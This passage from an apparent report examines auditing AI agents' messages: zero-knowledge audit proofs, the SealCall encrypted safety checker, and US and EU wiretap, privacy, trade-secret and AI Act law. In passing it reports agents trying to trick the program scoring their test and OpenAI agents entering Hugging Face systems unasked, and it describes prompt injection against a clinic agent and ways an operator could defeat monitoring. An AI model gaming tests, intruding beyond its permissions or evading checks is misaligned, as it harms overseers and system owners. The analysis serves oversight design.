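A small example uses the numbers from the Diffie–Hellman exchange, in which the purchasing agent's secret was 8 and its public value was 16, the remainder of 5⁸ divided by 23. The agent can prove that it knows the secret in three steps:

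1. It picks a random number, 3, and sends the remainder of 5³ divided by 23, which is 10.
2. The auditor replies with a random challenge, 2.
3. The agent computes 3 + 2 × 8 = 19 and sends the result.

The auditor checks that 5¹⁹ and 10 × 16² leave the same remainder when divided by 23, and both leave 7. An impostor could prepare a correct answer if it guessed the challenge in advance, but with large numbers it would almost certainly guess wrong. The auditor can't work out the 8 from the 19 because it doesn't know the random 3.

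To prove statements about messages, engineers translate a check into a large set of equations, called a circuit, and the operator proves that it has messages that satisfy all of them. Jing and Qi (2025), in *Zero-Knowledge Audit for Internet of Agents*, built such a system for MCP. At the end of a session, the agent sends an auditing service a proof, the number of messages of each type, and a hash of each message. The proof establishes that:

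- every message has the form {"type": "X"}, where X is one of eight known types;
- the agent has counted each type correctly;
- each published hash belongs to one of the hidden messages.

The circuit accepts messages of up to 64 bytes, which is too short for most real requests. It doesn't check prices, recipients or whether an agent followed its instructions. Jing and Qi also describe proofs of how many tokens an agent used and of whether its output was authentic, which would be useful for billing, but their circuit includes neither. It also doesn't prove that the agents exchanged the messages. An agent could invent eight harmless messages and prove that it had counted them correctly. To detect this, the auditor would have to compare the hashes with those from the other agent.

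The system also leaks more information than the paper acknowledges. Its hashes include no random number, so an auditor who suspects that a message is one of 10,000 possible offers can hash each offer and look for a match. An attacker who picks two messages can likewise hash both to tell which one a proof is about, which violates the paper's definition of privacy. Including a random number in each hash would fix this.

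Jing and Qi report an overhead of less than 4.14% for sessions of eight messages with three language models. The agents don't have to wait for the proof, because the system generates it after the conversation ends. But the paper also gives 4.14% as the share of time spent on verification alone, so the figure may leave out the work of producing the proof. In tests with 1 to 512 messages, that work grew faster than the number of messages, while verification time stayed roughly constant. The system also needs public parameters from a trusted authority. In most proof systems that require such a setup, whoever creates the parameters could forge proofs by keeping the secret values used to create them.

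A more useful circuit for the brake-cable deal would prove that every committed offer was at or below the agent's committed limit, without revealing the offers or the limit. Reid and colleagues suggest that agents use cryptographic claims of this kind to show, for example, that they have enough money without disclosing their balance. Proofs work well for numerical rules like these, but a claim that the agents did not collude is much harder to translate into equations.

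### Scoring data that stays encrypted

An outside company may be better than the operator at recognising dangerous behaviour, but the operator may not want to show it any data. Homomorphic encryption lets the outside company compute on ciphertext and return an encrypted result that only the operator can decrypt.

The small RSA example from the dispute over TLS shows how this is possible. The public numbers were 33 and 3, and the private one was 7. Encrypting 2 gives 8, and encrypting 4 gives 31. A server that sees only 8 and 31 can multiply them to get 248 and divide by 33, which leaves a remainder of 17. The owner of the private key decrypts 17 and gets 8, so the server has multiplied 2 and 4 without seeing either number. Modern methods can also add encrypted numbers and work on long lists of them.

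Luo, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Checks Become Privacy Risks*, use one of these methods, CKKS, in a system called SealCall. It checks the actions that an agent is about to take with its tools, such as sending a file, rather than messages between agents. A program under the operator's control converts the user's task, the proposed action and the relevant history into a list of numbers z, and encrypts it. The auditor's server compares z with encrypted examples of unsafe actions, p₁ to p_K, by multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. The operator's program decrypts these similarity scores and takes the highest:

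s = max(z · p₁, …, z · p_K)

If s reaches a threshold, the program blocks the action.

Luo and colleagues tested SealCall on 1,252 recorded actions, of which 535 were unsafe. It achieved an F1 score of 0.840. F1 combines the share of unsafe actions caught with the share of alarms that were correct. A perfect score is 1, and flagging every action would score about 0.60. SealCall blocked 11.2% of the safe actions. Encryption did not change the decision in any of 760 comparisons with unencrypted data, some of which used other scoring methods.

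With 256 numbers per action and 16 unsafe examples, each encrypted comparison took 0.176 seconds, about 9,000 times as long as the same calculation on plaintext. A check took 0.663 seconds on average, including data preparation but not network delays. That is acceptable for an agent that already spends several seconds on each step. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, scored better on the same inputs, at 0.913, and took only 0.043 seconds when encrypted.

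SealCall did much worse when the danger depended on what the user had authorised. In 80 test scenarios, Luo and colleagues kept the proposed action the same but varied details such as the permitted recipient or purpose, which made the action safe in some versions and unsafe in others. SealCall misjudged at least one version of every scenario. In another test, a simple classifier given only the names of the tools reached an F1 score of 0.846, compared with 0.812 for SealCall at the same setting. Much of SealCall's score may therefore come from recognising which tools are risky, without taking the situation into account. A scorer would have to take much more into account to judge whether €1.70 is a fair price or part of a cartel.

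The design protects the operator's data from the auditor, but a dishonest operator can defeat the check, since the operator prepares the input, decrypts the score and decides what to do about it. A competition authority couldn't rely on such a check, because a company fixing prices could feed in harmless messages or ignore the alarm. SealCall is better suited to a company that wants outside help in supervising its own agents. The operator must still trust the server, which could return a false score if it were malicious.

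Narrow private checks already work on a large scale. PPC Land's *Meta's Messenger gets a cryptographic shield nobody asked about but everyone needed* (2026) describes how Messenger checks links people open in encrypted chats against a database of millions of potentially malicious sites, without revealing the links to Meta's servers. Checking whether a link is on a list is much simpler than judging whether a conversation is innocent.

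### Questions chosen in advance

Apart from sealed and franked records, these methods answer only questions that somebody has prepared for.

| Method | A question about the brake-cable deal | When somebody has to choose it |
|---|---|---|
| Readable header | How many price offers did the agent send in March? | When the companies agree on the header's fields |
| Sealed record | What did message 14 contain? | At any time, if the operator kept the message and random number |
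| Franked message | Did the sales agent really offer €1.70? | At any time, if the recipient kept the message and its stamp |
| Program on protected hardware | Did any message mention a rival's prices? | When the parties approve the program |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Was every offer within the agent's limit? | When engineers write the circuit |
| Encrypted scoring | Does this message resemble known misconduct? | When the auditor selects the examples |

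An automatic check has this limit even when it can read plaintext. *AUDAGENT* (Zheng, Chen and Hu, 2025) describes a tool that watches an agent's data on the user's own device, but it checks that data against rules it has already translated from a privacy policy.

Investigations often begin with something odd and no clear question. Suppose three cable suppliers raise their prices by 8% in the same week. Their agents may have exchanged prices, or steel may have become more expensive. Each agent may also have learned on its own that undercutting the others doesn't pay. Reid and colleagues warn about this kind of independent learning and cite a study of German petrol stations. In markets with two or three competitors, margins rose by roughly 36% after the competitors adopted pricing algorithms, although the algorithms had no explicit way to communicate. Reid and colleagues recommend that marketplaces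 watch for prices that move together, which requires no access to messages. This monitoring could alert a competition authority to the cable prices but would not explain them.

The authority would have to search the messages without knowing in advance what to look for. Similarly, METR learned only from transcripts that many agents in the July attack aimed to trick the program that scored their test. A proof that all offers stayed within their limits would not help, and a scanner for rivals' prices would miss a conversation in coded language. With sealed records, the authority could open the offers from that week, find a reference to a third agent, and then ask for the conversation with that agent. The operators would need to have kept the messages, and the authority would need the legal power to make them open each message.

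## Privacy law on the contents of agent messages

Reading agents' messages requires a legal right as well as technical access. Legislators wrote most American and European privacy law with people's calls and emails in mind, and no court appears to have decided a case about messages between two agents. US federal law probably protects such messages as it protects email, and it allows monitoring if either company in a deal consents. EU law clearly protects personal data in the messages, but its separate rule on confidential communications may not cover messages between machines.

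### Messages that no person wrote

The US Wiretap Act makes it a crime to intercept an electronic communication. Offenders face up to five years in prison, and organisations face fines of up to $500,000, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Privacy*. The definition in the U.S. Code's *§ 2510. Definitions* covers any transfer of "signs, signals, writing, images, sounds, data, or intelligence of any nature" over a wire, radio or similar system that affects interstate or foreign commerce.

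This definition does not require a human author or reader. Congress did require a human elsewhere in the section, where a person must utter an "oral communication" and a "wire communication" must contain the human voice. Congress also excluded signals from tracking devices. No person composes those signals, so the exclusion would have been unnecessary if messages without a human author were already outside the Act. The purchasing agent's €1.62 offer is therefore almost certainly an electronic communication. If the two agents haggled by phone in synthetic voices, their call would probably be one too.

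The Act protects a message's contents, meaning its "substance, purport, or meaning". Until 1986 the definition also covered the parties' identities and the existence of the communication, but Congress removed both. Most metadata therefore gets much weaker protection than the contents.

### Companies as parties, not agents

Under the U.S. Code's *§ 2511. Interception and disclosure of wire, oral, or electronic communications prohibited* (2023), a party to a communication may lawfully intercept it, and so may anyone with one party's prior consent, unless the purpose is a crime or a tort (a civil wrong). The definitions do not include "party". They define a "person" as an individual, a company or a similar body, or an employee or agent of the government, a list that does not include software. Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, likewise writes in *Data protection and privacy risks*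 that AI agents are not legal entities and should not be considered as such.

Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, two companies can form a binding contract through "electronic agents" even if no individual reviewed what the software did. By analogy, the bicycle maker and the cable supplier are the parties to the brake-cable negotiation. The procurement company runs the agent that sends and receives the messages, so it might also be a party, or it might be only the bicycle maker's contractor. Its role hardly matters under federal law, because the bicycle maker can use their contract to consent to the procurement company's logging.

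It is less clear whether an agent can give that consent. Suppose the broker's system displays a notice that it analyses all messages, and the purchasing agent continues the exchange. Knodel and colleagues point out that American courts often treat continued use of a website as implied consent to its terms, so the broker could argue that the bicycle maker had agreed. That argument would be much harder to make under the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, which requires consent to be informed, specific and unambiguous. Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, warns in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026) that an agent could give consent or enter contracts for its user by mistake or because of an attack, and it wants companies to put controls on automated consent. The safest course is for people at both companies to agree on the monitoring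 terms before the agents exchange messages.

The Act assumes that a person is behind every action, which causes more trouble when an agent breaks into a computer. The computer's owner may let investigators intercept the messages of a "computer trespasser", meaning a person who uses the computer without authorization. When OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's systems in July, no person at OpenAI had told them to. A court could treat OpenAI as the trespasser because it ran the software. That seems sensible, since otherwise the law would protect an intruding agent's messages better than a human intruder's.

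### What the broker may read and pass on

With TLS on each hop, the broker holds every offer in plaintext. Its staff may intercept and use messages where this is a "necessary incident" to providing the service or protecting the broker's rights or property. That should cover routing messages and tracing a failed delivery, but not reading offers in order to sell price forecasts to other cable makers.

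The closest precedent is *United States v. Councilman* (2005). Prosecutors alleged that a company that listed rare books online and gave dealers email accounts had secretly copied Amazon's messages to those dealers to gain a commercial advantage. A federal appeals court let the prosecution go ahead, ruling that copying emails during their brief storage on the way to delivery could be interception. An agent broker's queue similarly stores messages briefly before delivering them.

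A provider that serves the public also must not give outsiders the contents of a message in transit unless the sender or a recipient consents. It may, however, report the contents to the police if it came across them inadvertently and they seem to concern a crime. A technician who happens to see evidence of price-fixing while repairing the message queue could therefore report it, but a broker that searched every message for price-fixing could not rely on this exception.

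Once the broker has stored a message, the Stored Communications Act applies. The U.S. Code's *§ 2702. Voluntary disclosure of customer communications or records* forbids public messaging services from knowingly disclosing the contents of stored messages. Storage and processing services have a similar duty, but only if they are not authorized to access the contents to provide other services, according to an older edition of the U.S. Code (2010). If the procurement company accepts terms that let a log archive mine its messages to build other products, the company may lose this protection.

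The Stored Communications Act gives metadata little protection. It limits when public providers can give customer records to the government, but not when they can give them to private companies. The Act would not stop the broker from telling a rival that the bicycle maker had exchanged messages with three suppliers on Monday, though the broker's contract might forbid this.

These restrictions on disclosure do not apply to a company that provides messaging only for its own agents. The Act's ban on breaking into stored messages does not cover access that the provider authorizes, so OpenAI was free to read its agents' message board. Users may also authorize access to their own messages. Amazon's November 2025 lawsuit against Perplexity raises a related question under other laws. According to Mondaq's *How 2 Tech Statutes Are Being Applied to Agentic AI*, the question is who may authorize access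 to an online service when an agent acts for a user.

A careless setup can weaken the law's protection. Both Acts allow anyone to read messages on a system "configured so that such electronic communication is readily accessible to the general public". Moltbook's private conversations were open to anyone who found the key in its web page. An intruder might argue that this made the conversations readily accessible. Moltbook would reply that it never intended to publish them. If the agents had encrypted their messages end to end, the intruder could hardly make that argument about the messages' contents.

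### When the police need a warrant

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 requires a warrant for messages that a provider has held in electronic storage for 180 days or less. For older messages, investigators can use a subpoena or a court order that is easier to get than a warrant, provided they notify the customer. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), investigators had obtained about 27,000 of a businessman's emails without a warrant. A federal appeals court ruled that the Constitution requires one for the contents of emails held by a provider, whatever their age. The ruling binds federal courts in only four states, but the Department of Justice and the large providers have generally followed it elsewhere.

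The judges reasoned that email had taken over the role of letters and phone calls, and that the government can't read a letter just because the post office is carrying it. Applying this reasoning to an offer written by software is an argument by analogy, though a good one, because the Constitution protects a company's papers as well as a person's. However, the court added that a customer might lose this protection if the provider had said it would "audit, inspect, and monitor" emails. A broker that advertises constant inspection of agents' messages could therefore make it easier for the police to get those messages without a warrant.

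The warrant rule limits searches of the provider. Investigators can also demand records from the companies themselves, under different rules.

### *Ambriz v. Google* and the all-party rule

California law is stricter than federal law. Mondaq summarises section 631(a) of the California Invasion of Privacy Act as barring anyone from reading a message in transit without the consent of all parties. A company doesn't eavesdrop on its own conversations, so lawsuits over AI services often depend on whether the AI vendor is part of the company or a third party.

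In *Ambriz v. Google*, people who had phoned customer service lines sued Google over its Cloud Contact Center AI, software that can talk to callers as a "virtual agent" or help human staff during calls. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed the first complaint, which was about a call to Verizon, but allowed the plaintiff to try again (*Order Granting Motion to Dismiss*). On 10 February 2025 the court let an expanded version go ahead, according to ZwillGen's *Federal Judge Allows Google Customer Service AI Class Action to Proceed* (2025).

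Google argued that it only supplied a tool to its business customers. FBT Gibbons' *CIPA Litigation and the Technological Capability to Violate California's Privacy Laws* explains that courts had split over such arguments. Under the "extension" test, a vendor is a third party only if it used the conversation for its own purposes, while under the "capability" test it is enough that the vendor could have done so. The court chose the capability test, following the earlier *Javier v. Assurance IQ* decision, as Goodwin's *AI Voice Products Subject to California Invasion of Privacy Claims* (2025) notes. It decided only that the plaintiffs had alleged enough for the case to continue, not that Google had broken the law.

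Other judges have since ruled similarly. In *Taylor v. ConverseNow*, a woman ordered a pizza by phone from Domino's, thinking she was talking to an employee. ConverseNow's AI system took the call and recorded her name, address and card details, according to Wilson Sonsini's *U.S. Federal Court Allows CIPA Class Action Against AI Customer Service Provider* (2025). Privacy World's *Extra Large PII-zza* (2025) reports that the judge allowed the case to proceed and cited a "growing number" of courts that use the capability test. The plaintiff had also alleged that ConverseNow used customers' calls to improve its product, so her claim might have survived under either test. In August 2026 another judge refused to dismiss wiretapping claims against Otter.ai, whose software transcribes conversations, according to Dinzeo's *AI changes the conversation around California's wiretap law* (2026). But the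 law firm Jones Walker describes the case law as still divided and highly dependent on the facts.

The capability test would be strict if courts applied it to agents, because any model provider that receives plaintext can technically learn from it, even if its contract forbids this. If the supplier sends its €1.70 offer from California, the procurement company and its model provider could both count as third parties, and both would need the supplier's consent. Section 631(a) applies to messages sent from or received in California, but it may be hard to determine where an agent sends or receives a message. Nobody knows whether the section would apply if one agent ran in a Californian data centre while both companies were elsewhere.

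The brake-cable deal differs from these cases in ways that favour the procurement company. The callers didn't know that another company's software was listening, whereas the supplier knows it is dealing with software. The harm is different too. Holland & Knight (2026) explain that the plaintiff in *Lisota v. Heartland Dental*, a federal case about calls to dental clinics, could sue because secret listening resembles the tort of intruding on someone's private affairs. A company generally has no personal privacy to invade, so the supplier would have to show another harm, such as a leaked price list. A patient whose clinic's agent discussed their treatment in front of an unannounced vendor would have a much stronger case.

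### Hiring a firm to watch the traffic

Suppose the procurement company hires an outside firm to read its agents' messages for signs of fraud. Under federal law, the bicycle maker's consent should make this legal, unless the firm intercepts the messages for the purpose of committing a crime or tort. The people suing Otter.ai argue that training AI on their conversations counts as such a purpose, according to Morrison Foerster's *A MoFo Privacy Minute Q&A*. In a hospital case in March 2026, a Massachusetts federal court read this exception narrowly and required a stronger showing of intent, according to Inside Class Actions' *Data Privacy and Cybersecurity*.

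The firm might have a further defence if it provides the communication service itself. In *Lisota*, an AI phone service transcribed patients' calls and analysed their mood. The judge dismissed the federal claim because the provider had acted in the ordinary course of its business. Even refining its AI with call data was "at minimum incidental" to the service, according to Inside Class Actions. Under California's capability test, being able to reuse the data in this way could make a vendor an eavesdropper. A monitoring firm that works for operators in several states therefore can't assume that the same practice is lawful in all of them.

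The operator can reduce this risk by getting the supplier's written consent to the monitoring. The operator could also run the firm's software on its own machines and send the firm only alerts that contain no message text. The firm would then have no messages to reuse, which is a stronger defense under the capability test than a promise not to reuse them.

US consumer-protection law also forbids deceptive claims, including vendors' claims about encryption. Knodel and colleagues describe a mortgage company that settled with the FTC after advertising that it encrypted customers' data, when it had encrypted the data in transit but not after receiving it. They conclude from this and similar cases that an app sold as end-to-end encrypted must keep data encrypted throughout, by default. An agent platform that advertised end-to-end encryption while sending plaintext to a monitoring firm would risk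 the same complaint, though the FTC chooses which cases to pursue.

### Confidential communications in Europe

Article 5(1) of the EU's 2002 ePrivacy Directive requires national laws to protect the confidentiality of communications. These laws must forbid anyone other than the users from listening to, storing or otherwise intercepting messages without the users' consent, unless the law authorizes it. The rule applies to public networks and publicly available communications services. The Directive defines a user as a natural person.

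When two agents negotiate overnight, it is unclear who the user is. A court might choose the employee who set up the purchasing agent, but that employee may never learn that the conversation took place. The broker may not legally be a communications service if it connects only software and leaves the transmission to internet providers. Article 5(1) does apply to those providers' networks, so it should protect the agents' messages from wiretapping, but it is much less certain that it prevents the broker from reading them.

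The European Commission tried to settle the point in 2017 by proposing a regulation to replace the Directive. Under the preamble, confidentiality should also apply to communication between machines. The Parliament and the governments never agreed on a text, and in February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal. Its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments proposed in November 2025, would change the Directive's rules on cookies but not Article 5(1). The temporary law on scanning chats for child abuse material exempts services from Article 5(1), but it was written for conversations between people.

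Article 5(2) may be more useful for business deals because it allows national laws that let companies record communications as evidence of a commercial transaction. Where such a law exists, the procurement company could rely on it to keep a record of the €1.62 offer and the replies.

### A patient's data under the GDPR

The GDPR applies to any message that contains information about an identifiable person, even if an AI agent wrote it. In the brake-cable negotiation, it covers the name and phone number of the supplier's sales manager but not an offer of €1.62 a cable, so most of the negotiation is outside its scope. It covers almost everything a clinic's agent sends about a patient.

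Unlike the courts, data protection authorities have already addressed agents directly. The AEPD published a 71-page guide in February 2026, and Freshfields' *Autonomous AI agents and the GDPR* found nothing of comparable depth from any other European authority. The same month, the Dutch authority warned that companies remain fully accountable for the risks of their agents, according to Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance*. In its report, which looks ahead and is not formal guidance, the ICO expresses concern that agents conversing with each other unseen by humans will make it harder to tell how and where organisations use personal data.

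One of the AEPD's examples is a clinic whose agent automatically sends patient data to an insurer. Both organisations are controllers, so each decides why and how it uses the data and must answer for that use. An outside company that runs the clinic's agent, or a model provider that receives patient data to do the clinic's work, is normally a processor, which may use the data only on the clinic's instructions. If the provider also trains its model on the data, it is using the data for its own purpose, and the AEPD expects the clinic to find out whether this is lawful. The vendor's freedom to reuse data therefore matters in Spain as well as in California, though the GDPR regulates a processor even if it never reuses the data.

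The clinic needs a legal basis for using the data and, because the data concerns health, must also meet one of the exceptions in Article 9 of the GDPR. If the agent only takes over a clerk's task, with the same data and the same recipients, the AEPD sees no need for a new legal basis. Any additional use needs its own legal basis. If the clinic relies on its "legitimate interests", it must identify them, show that the use is necessary, and check that the patient's interests don't outweigh them. It must also tell patients about new recipients, such as a model provider.

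The minimisation principle limits data to what each purpose requires. In the AEPD's example, an agent checks whether an employee is on an event's guest list. It could download the whole list, ask the organiser about that name, or use a zero-knowledge method that exposes nobody. The AEPD also applies the principle to each step of a task. A program that checks an email's grammar doesn't need the recipient's name, and the program that sends it doesn't need to analyse the text. By that logic, a broker passing messages between a clinic and an insurer needs their addresses but not the diagnosis. End-to-end encryption enforces this limit by hiding the diagnosis from the broker.

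Chapman links the purpose and expiry fields in the draft for encrypting A2A messages to the GDPR's rules on purpose limitation, data minimisation and storage limitation. From these fields, the insurer's agent would learn why the clinic sent a bill and when to delete it. The draft makes no claim that using the fields is enough to comply with the GDPR.

Article 32 of the GDPR lists encryption as a possible security measure but does not require it in every case. A controller's obligations depend on the risk and the cost, among other factors. A clinic would struggle to justify letting an outside broker read diagnoses if it could easily prevent this, but a bicycle maker could more easily defend sending a sales manager's phone number over TLS alone. After a breach, Article 34 does not require the clinic to notify each patient if encryption made the stolen data unreadable to the thief.

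Encryption does not make an agent safe to use with medical records. The AEPD recommends the "Rule of 2" as a minimum safeguard, under which an agent should not simultaneously read untrusted input, have access to sensitive data and act automatically. A clinic's agent breaks this rule if it accepts outside messages, opens patient files and replies without supervision. An attacker could send it an encrypted message with instructions to reveal a file, and the agent would decrypt it like any other.

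A broker that carries only ciphertext might argue that the GDPR doesn't apply to the contents of the messages. In *EDPS v SRB* (September 2025), the EU's Court of Justice accepted that data with the names replaced by codes may be personal data for the organisation that can identify people but not for a recipient that can't. The broker would have to extend this ruling to ciphertext by analogy, and the argument would not cover the metadata, which could reveal that someone's AI assistant contacts a cancer clinic every week.

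American health privacy law is stricter for such a broker. Under HIPAA, a clinic needs a special contract with most companies that handle patient data for it. In guidance from 2016, the US health department applied this requirement even to a cloud company that stores encrypted records and has no key. The department exempts companies that only transmit data, but a broker that keeps messages until the insurer's agent is ready may not qualify.

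### Logs and the people in them

A complete log of an agent's messages can contain personal data that nobody will ever need. The Spanish data protection authority (AEPD) points out that recording all of a person's communications is certain to affect their rights, so an organisation must show from the start that doing so is proportionate. But the AEPD also wants organisations to be able to trace what data an agent used, where the data came from and which outside services received it.

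Its solution is to log content in as few places as possible. A shared component, such as a language model that serves several departments, would record the source and type of each request but not its text. Each business process would keep its own record under its own rules, with pseudonyms and a deletion date. A patient has the right to ask what data the clinic holds, so the clinic must be able to find that patient in the logs. This is harder if the messages are in an encrypted archive that nobody can search.

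Logs can also expose employees. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), an employer had asked a sales engineer to open a Yahoo Messenger account to answer customers' questions. The employer monitored the account for about a week, transcribed his messages, including some to his fiancée and his brother, and dismissed him for private use of the company's internet. The European Court of Human Rights ruled by 11 votes to 6 that Romania had failed to protect his private life. Romanian judges had not properly examined whether the employer had warned him about the extent of the monitoring or could have used a less intrusive method than reading the messages.

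*Bărbulescu* allows some monitoring at work. It has little bearing on a log of two agents negotiating a cable purchase, but it becomes relevant when an employee talks to one of them. For example, a buyer might tell the purchasing agent to postpone a call because of a medical appointment, and the agent might pass the reason on to the supplier. Under the court's criteria, the company should probably tell employees in advance that it logs these conversations, limit who can read them, and check the metadata before opening the text. A company that gives each employee a personal assistant should take more care than one that runs only a purchasing agent, because the assistant's log could record much of the employee's private life.

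### Weakening encryption for everyone

In 2017 Russia's security service ordered Telegram to provide the means to decrypt the messages of six users suspected of terrorism. Telegram replied that it could not do this for end-to-end encrypted chats without weakening the encryption for all its users. Anton Podchasov, a Telegram user, took Russia to the European Court of Human Rights.

In *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights unanimously found that the Russian law violated the right to respect for private life and correspondence. It objected to the law's decryption duty because it would affect people under no suspicion. Russia had already left the Council of Europe, but the court could still judge events from before its departure. The ruling is a strong precedent for the Council's 46 member states, including Britain, in cases about people using encrypted apps.

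Applying it to agents requires arguing partly by analogy. The court has protected companies' offices and correspondence under the same article, though it gives governments more latitude with businesses. An order to build an escrow key into every agent's messages would closely resemble the Russian demand, but an order for the procurement company's log of one negotiation would not, because it would leave everyone else's encryption intact.

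The court also objected to a part of the Russian law unrelated to encryption. Services had to store the contents of all users' messages for up to six months, and the security service could read them without adequate safeguards. A law that made every operator keep all its agents' messages for five years would have a similar weakness, even if it did not restrict encryption. The government could defend it more easily if the companies held the records themselves and a judge had to approve each government request. Limiting the duty to commercial transactions would also help, since it would then not cover a personal assistant's messages to a clinic.

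## Trade secrets and legal powers to demand messages

Privacy law covers little of the brake-cable negotiation, because prices and quantities don't identify anyone. The companies' main legal protection is trade-secret law, which lets them sue people who steal or leak valuable confidential information. It does little to stop courts and regulators from demanding the messages. A company that can read its agents' messages generally has to produce them in readable form, but few laws require it to record them.

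### What counts as a trade secret

The EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 protects information that is secret, has commercial value because it is secret, and whose holder has taken reasonable steps to protect it, as Margoni and King explain in *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (2026). The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of the same year has nearly the same test. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and it must have economic value because others who could profit from it don't know it and can't easily find it out by proper means. Neither law has a register of trade secrets, so a company may not find out whether its information qualified until a court decides.

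Several things in the brake-cable negotiation, or behind it, could qualify:

| Information | Why it may be a trade secret | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The €1.85 limit and the March deadline | The supplier could use either to raise its price | Both lose their value once the deal closes |
| The €1.62 offer | Rival buyers could learn what the bicycle maker pays | The supplier knows it and may have no duty to keep it secret |
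| The supplier's customer list and discounts | Competitors could approach the same customers | Customers may talk about their own terms |
| The sales agent's instructions | They contain the supplier's bargaining strategy | The agent may reveal them in conversation |
| The model's behaviour | The training behind it may have cost a lot | Anyone who deals with the agent can observe it |

An influential 1939 summary of American law required a trade secret to be in continuous use, which ruled out the amount of a secret bid. Modern US statutes dropped that requirement, so the €1.85 limit could be a trade secret for the few days it matters.

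An agent's instructions are a newer kind of secret. In February 2025 OpenEvidence, which makes an AI search tool for doctors, sued a competitor, Pathway Medical. It alleged that Pathway had used someone else's medical credentials to access the tool and then tricked it into revealing its instructions. US law treats misrepresentation as an improper way to acquire a secret, so a false identity would strengthen such a claim. The law is less clear if the purchasing agent just asks the sales agent for its lowest price and the sales agent answers.

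Behaviour is the hardest to protect, although it may be the most valuable. Maienza notes in *Trade secrets in the AI era* that an AI system's competitive edge often lies in how its developer trained it, not in its source code. The training method can be a trade secret, but both the EU and the US allow people to study a product they obtained lawfully. A purchasing agent that asks for prices at 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 cables can work out much of the supplier's discount schedule without breaking the law.

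The number of questions may matter, though. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a program had copied millions of life-insurance quotes from a public website. Anyone could lawfully request a quote, but a US appeals court held that taking so many could still amount to stealing the underlying database. An agent that requests a million quotes therefore runs a greater legal risk than one that requests ten.

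Margoni and King think the EU test for trade secrets generally fits well-defined know-how better than diffuse collections of training data from public sources. By similar reasoning, the supplier could claim its discount schedule as a trade secret but would struggle to claim a whole year of its agent's messages.

### Secrets that pass through a broker

If the two agents use only TLS, the broker can read every offer. No court appears to have decided whether a company loses trade secret protection by letting an agent broker read its offers, but older American cases suggest that the broker's contract matters more than the encryption.

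In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court wrote that owners lose a trade secret if they disclose it to people who have no duty to keep it confidential. Sharing it with people who have that duty is usually safe. In *Rockwell v. DEV* (1991), a maker of printing presses had given drawings of its parts to outside manufacturers that had promised to protect them. An appeals court let the company's claim go to trial, reasoning that a precaution is worth requiring only if its benefit justifies its cost. A broker that promises confidentiality and uses the offers only to deliver them is in much the same position as those manufacturers. If the broker's terms allow it to analyse offers and sell price forecasts, the bicycle maker's claim is much weaker.

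The court also relied on cost in *DuPont v. Christopher* (1970), in which photographers flew over a half-built chemical plant to learn how it worked. It ruled that DuPont did not have to put a roof over the site. End-to-end encryption is far cheaper than a roof, and if most agent platforms come to offer it, a judge may ask why a company let a broker with rival customers read its plans. For now, a company that uses TLS and a good contract would probably pass the test for cable prices. A company that sends a secret manufacturing process the same way takes a greater risk, because what counts as reasonable measures depends on the circumstances. Sending either without encryption would be hard to defend, since TLS is standard and costs almost nothing.

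End-to-end encryption does not stop the supplier from repeating the €1.62 offer to another customer, so the bicycle maker needs a confidentiality agreement with the supplier. The signed purpose field in Chapman's draft could show that the supplier knew of a restriction, but not that the supplier agreed to it. The bicycle maker also has to protect its own copies of the messages. A court may give little weight to the encryption if every employee and contractor can open the log.

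### What A2A lets an auditor inspect

A2A's design may help a company show that it took reasonable measures to protect its trade secrets. Its documentation calls agents "opaque". The Agentic AI Foundation explains that this means an agent doesn't get access to the other agent's tools, memory, model or plan. A2A's introduction on GitHub lists protecting intellectual property as one reason for this design.

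In the brake-cable deal, the purchasing agent's view looks like this:

| Visible to the purchasing agent | Hidden from it |
|---|---|
| The sales agent's card, with its skills and login methods | Its instructions and its lowest acceptable price |
| The messages and files that the sales agent sends | Its request to the warehouse system |
| The state of the task, such as "working" or "completed" | Its reason for offering €1.70 on a larger order |

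An auditor who gets only the bicycle maker's A2A records sees the left-hand column. A2A's guidance for businesses recommends that agents include a trace number in the headers of each request, so that engineers can follow one piece of work through several systems. It also recommends audit trails for important events, such as creating a task or accessing sensitive data. If the supplier follows this advice, the supplier's auditor could connect the €1.70 offer with the stock query that the sales agent made a few seconds earlier.

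The A2A protocol limits only what agents show each other. The supplier can still give an auditor its agent's instructions, tool results and model transcripts, which are the records METR needed to understand the message board at OpenAI. But A2A doesn't require these records, so an operator can follow the protocol fully and have none to give an auditor. An auditor who wants them needs a contract or a law that makes the operator keep them.

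### The EU AI Act's event logs

The EU's AI Act requires logs only for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Under *Article 12*, such a system must be able to automatically record, throughout its life, events that help to identify risks and monitor how the system works. The article lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. It has no general rule that a system must record the text of its messages. A hiring agent's log might therefore show that it contacted another agent at 14:03 but not what it wrote, unless the text was needed to identify a risk.

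Under the Act, the provider is the company that develops a system and puts its name on it, and the deployer is the company that uses it. *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, and deployers have a similar duty. *Art. 21 AI Act Cooperation with competent authorities* lets an authority send the provider a reasoned request for access to the logs. The article doesn't mention encryption, but handing over an unreadable log would hardly count as giving access. If the authority asks for a log a year after it was made, the provider might already have lawfully deleted it.

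None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products such as medical devices. An agent that buys brake cables belongs to neither group, so these logging rules would not cover it even after those dates.

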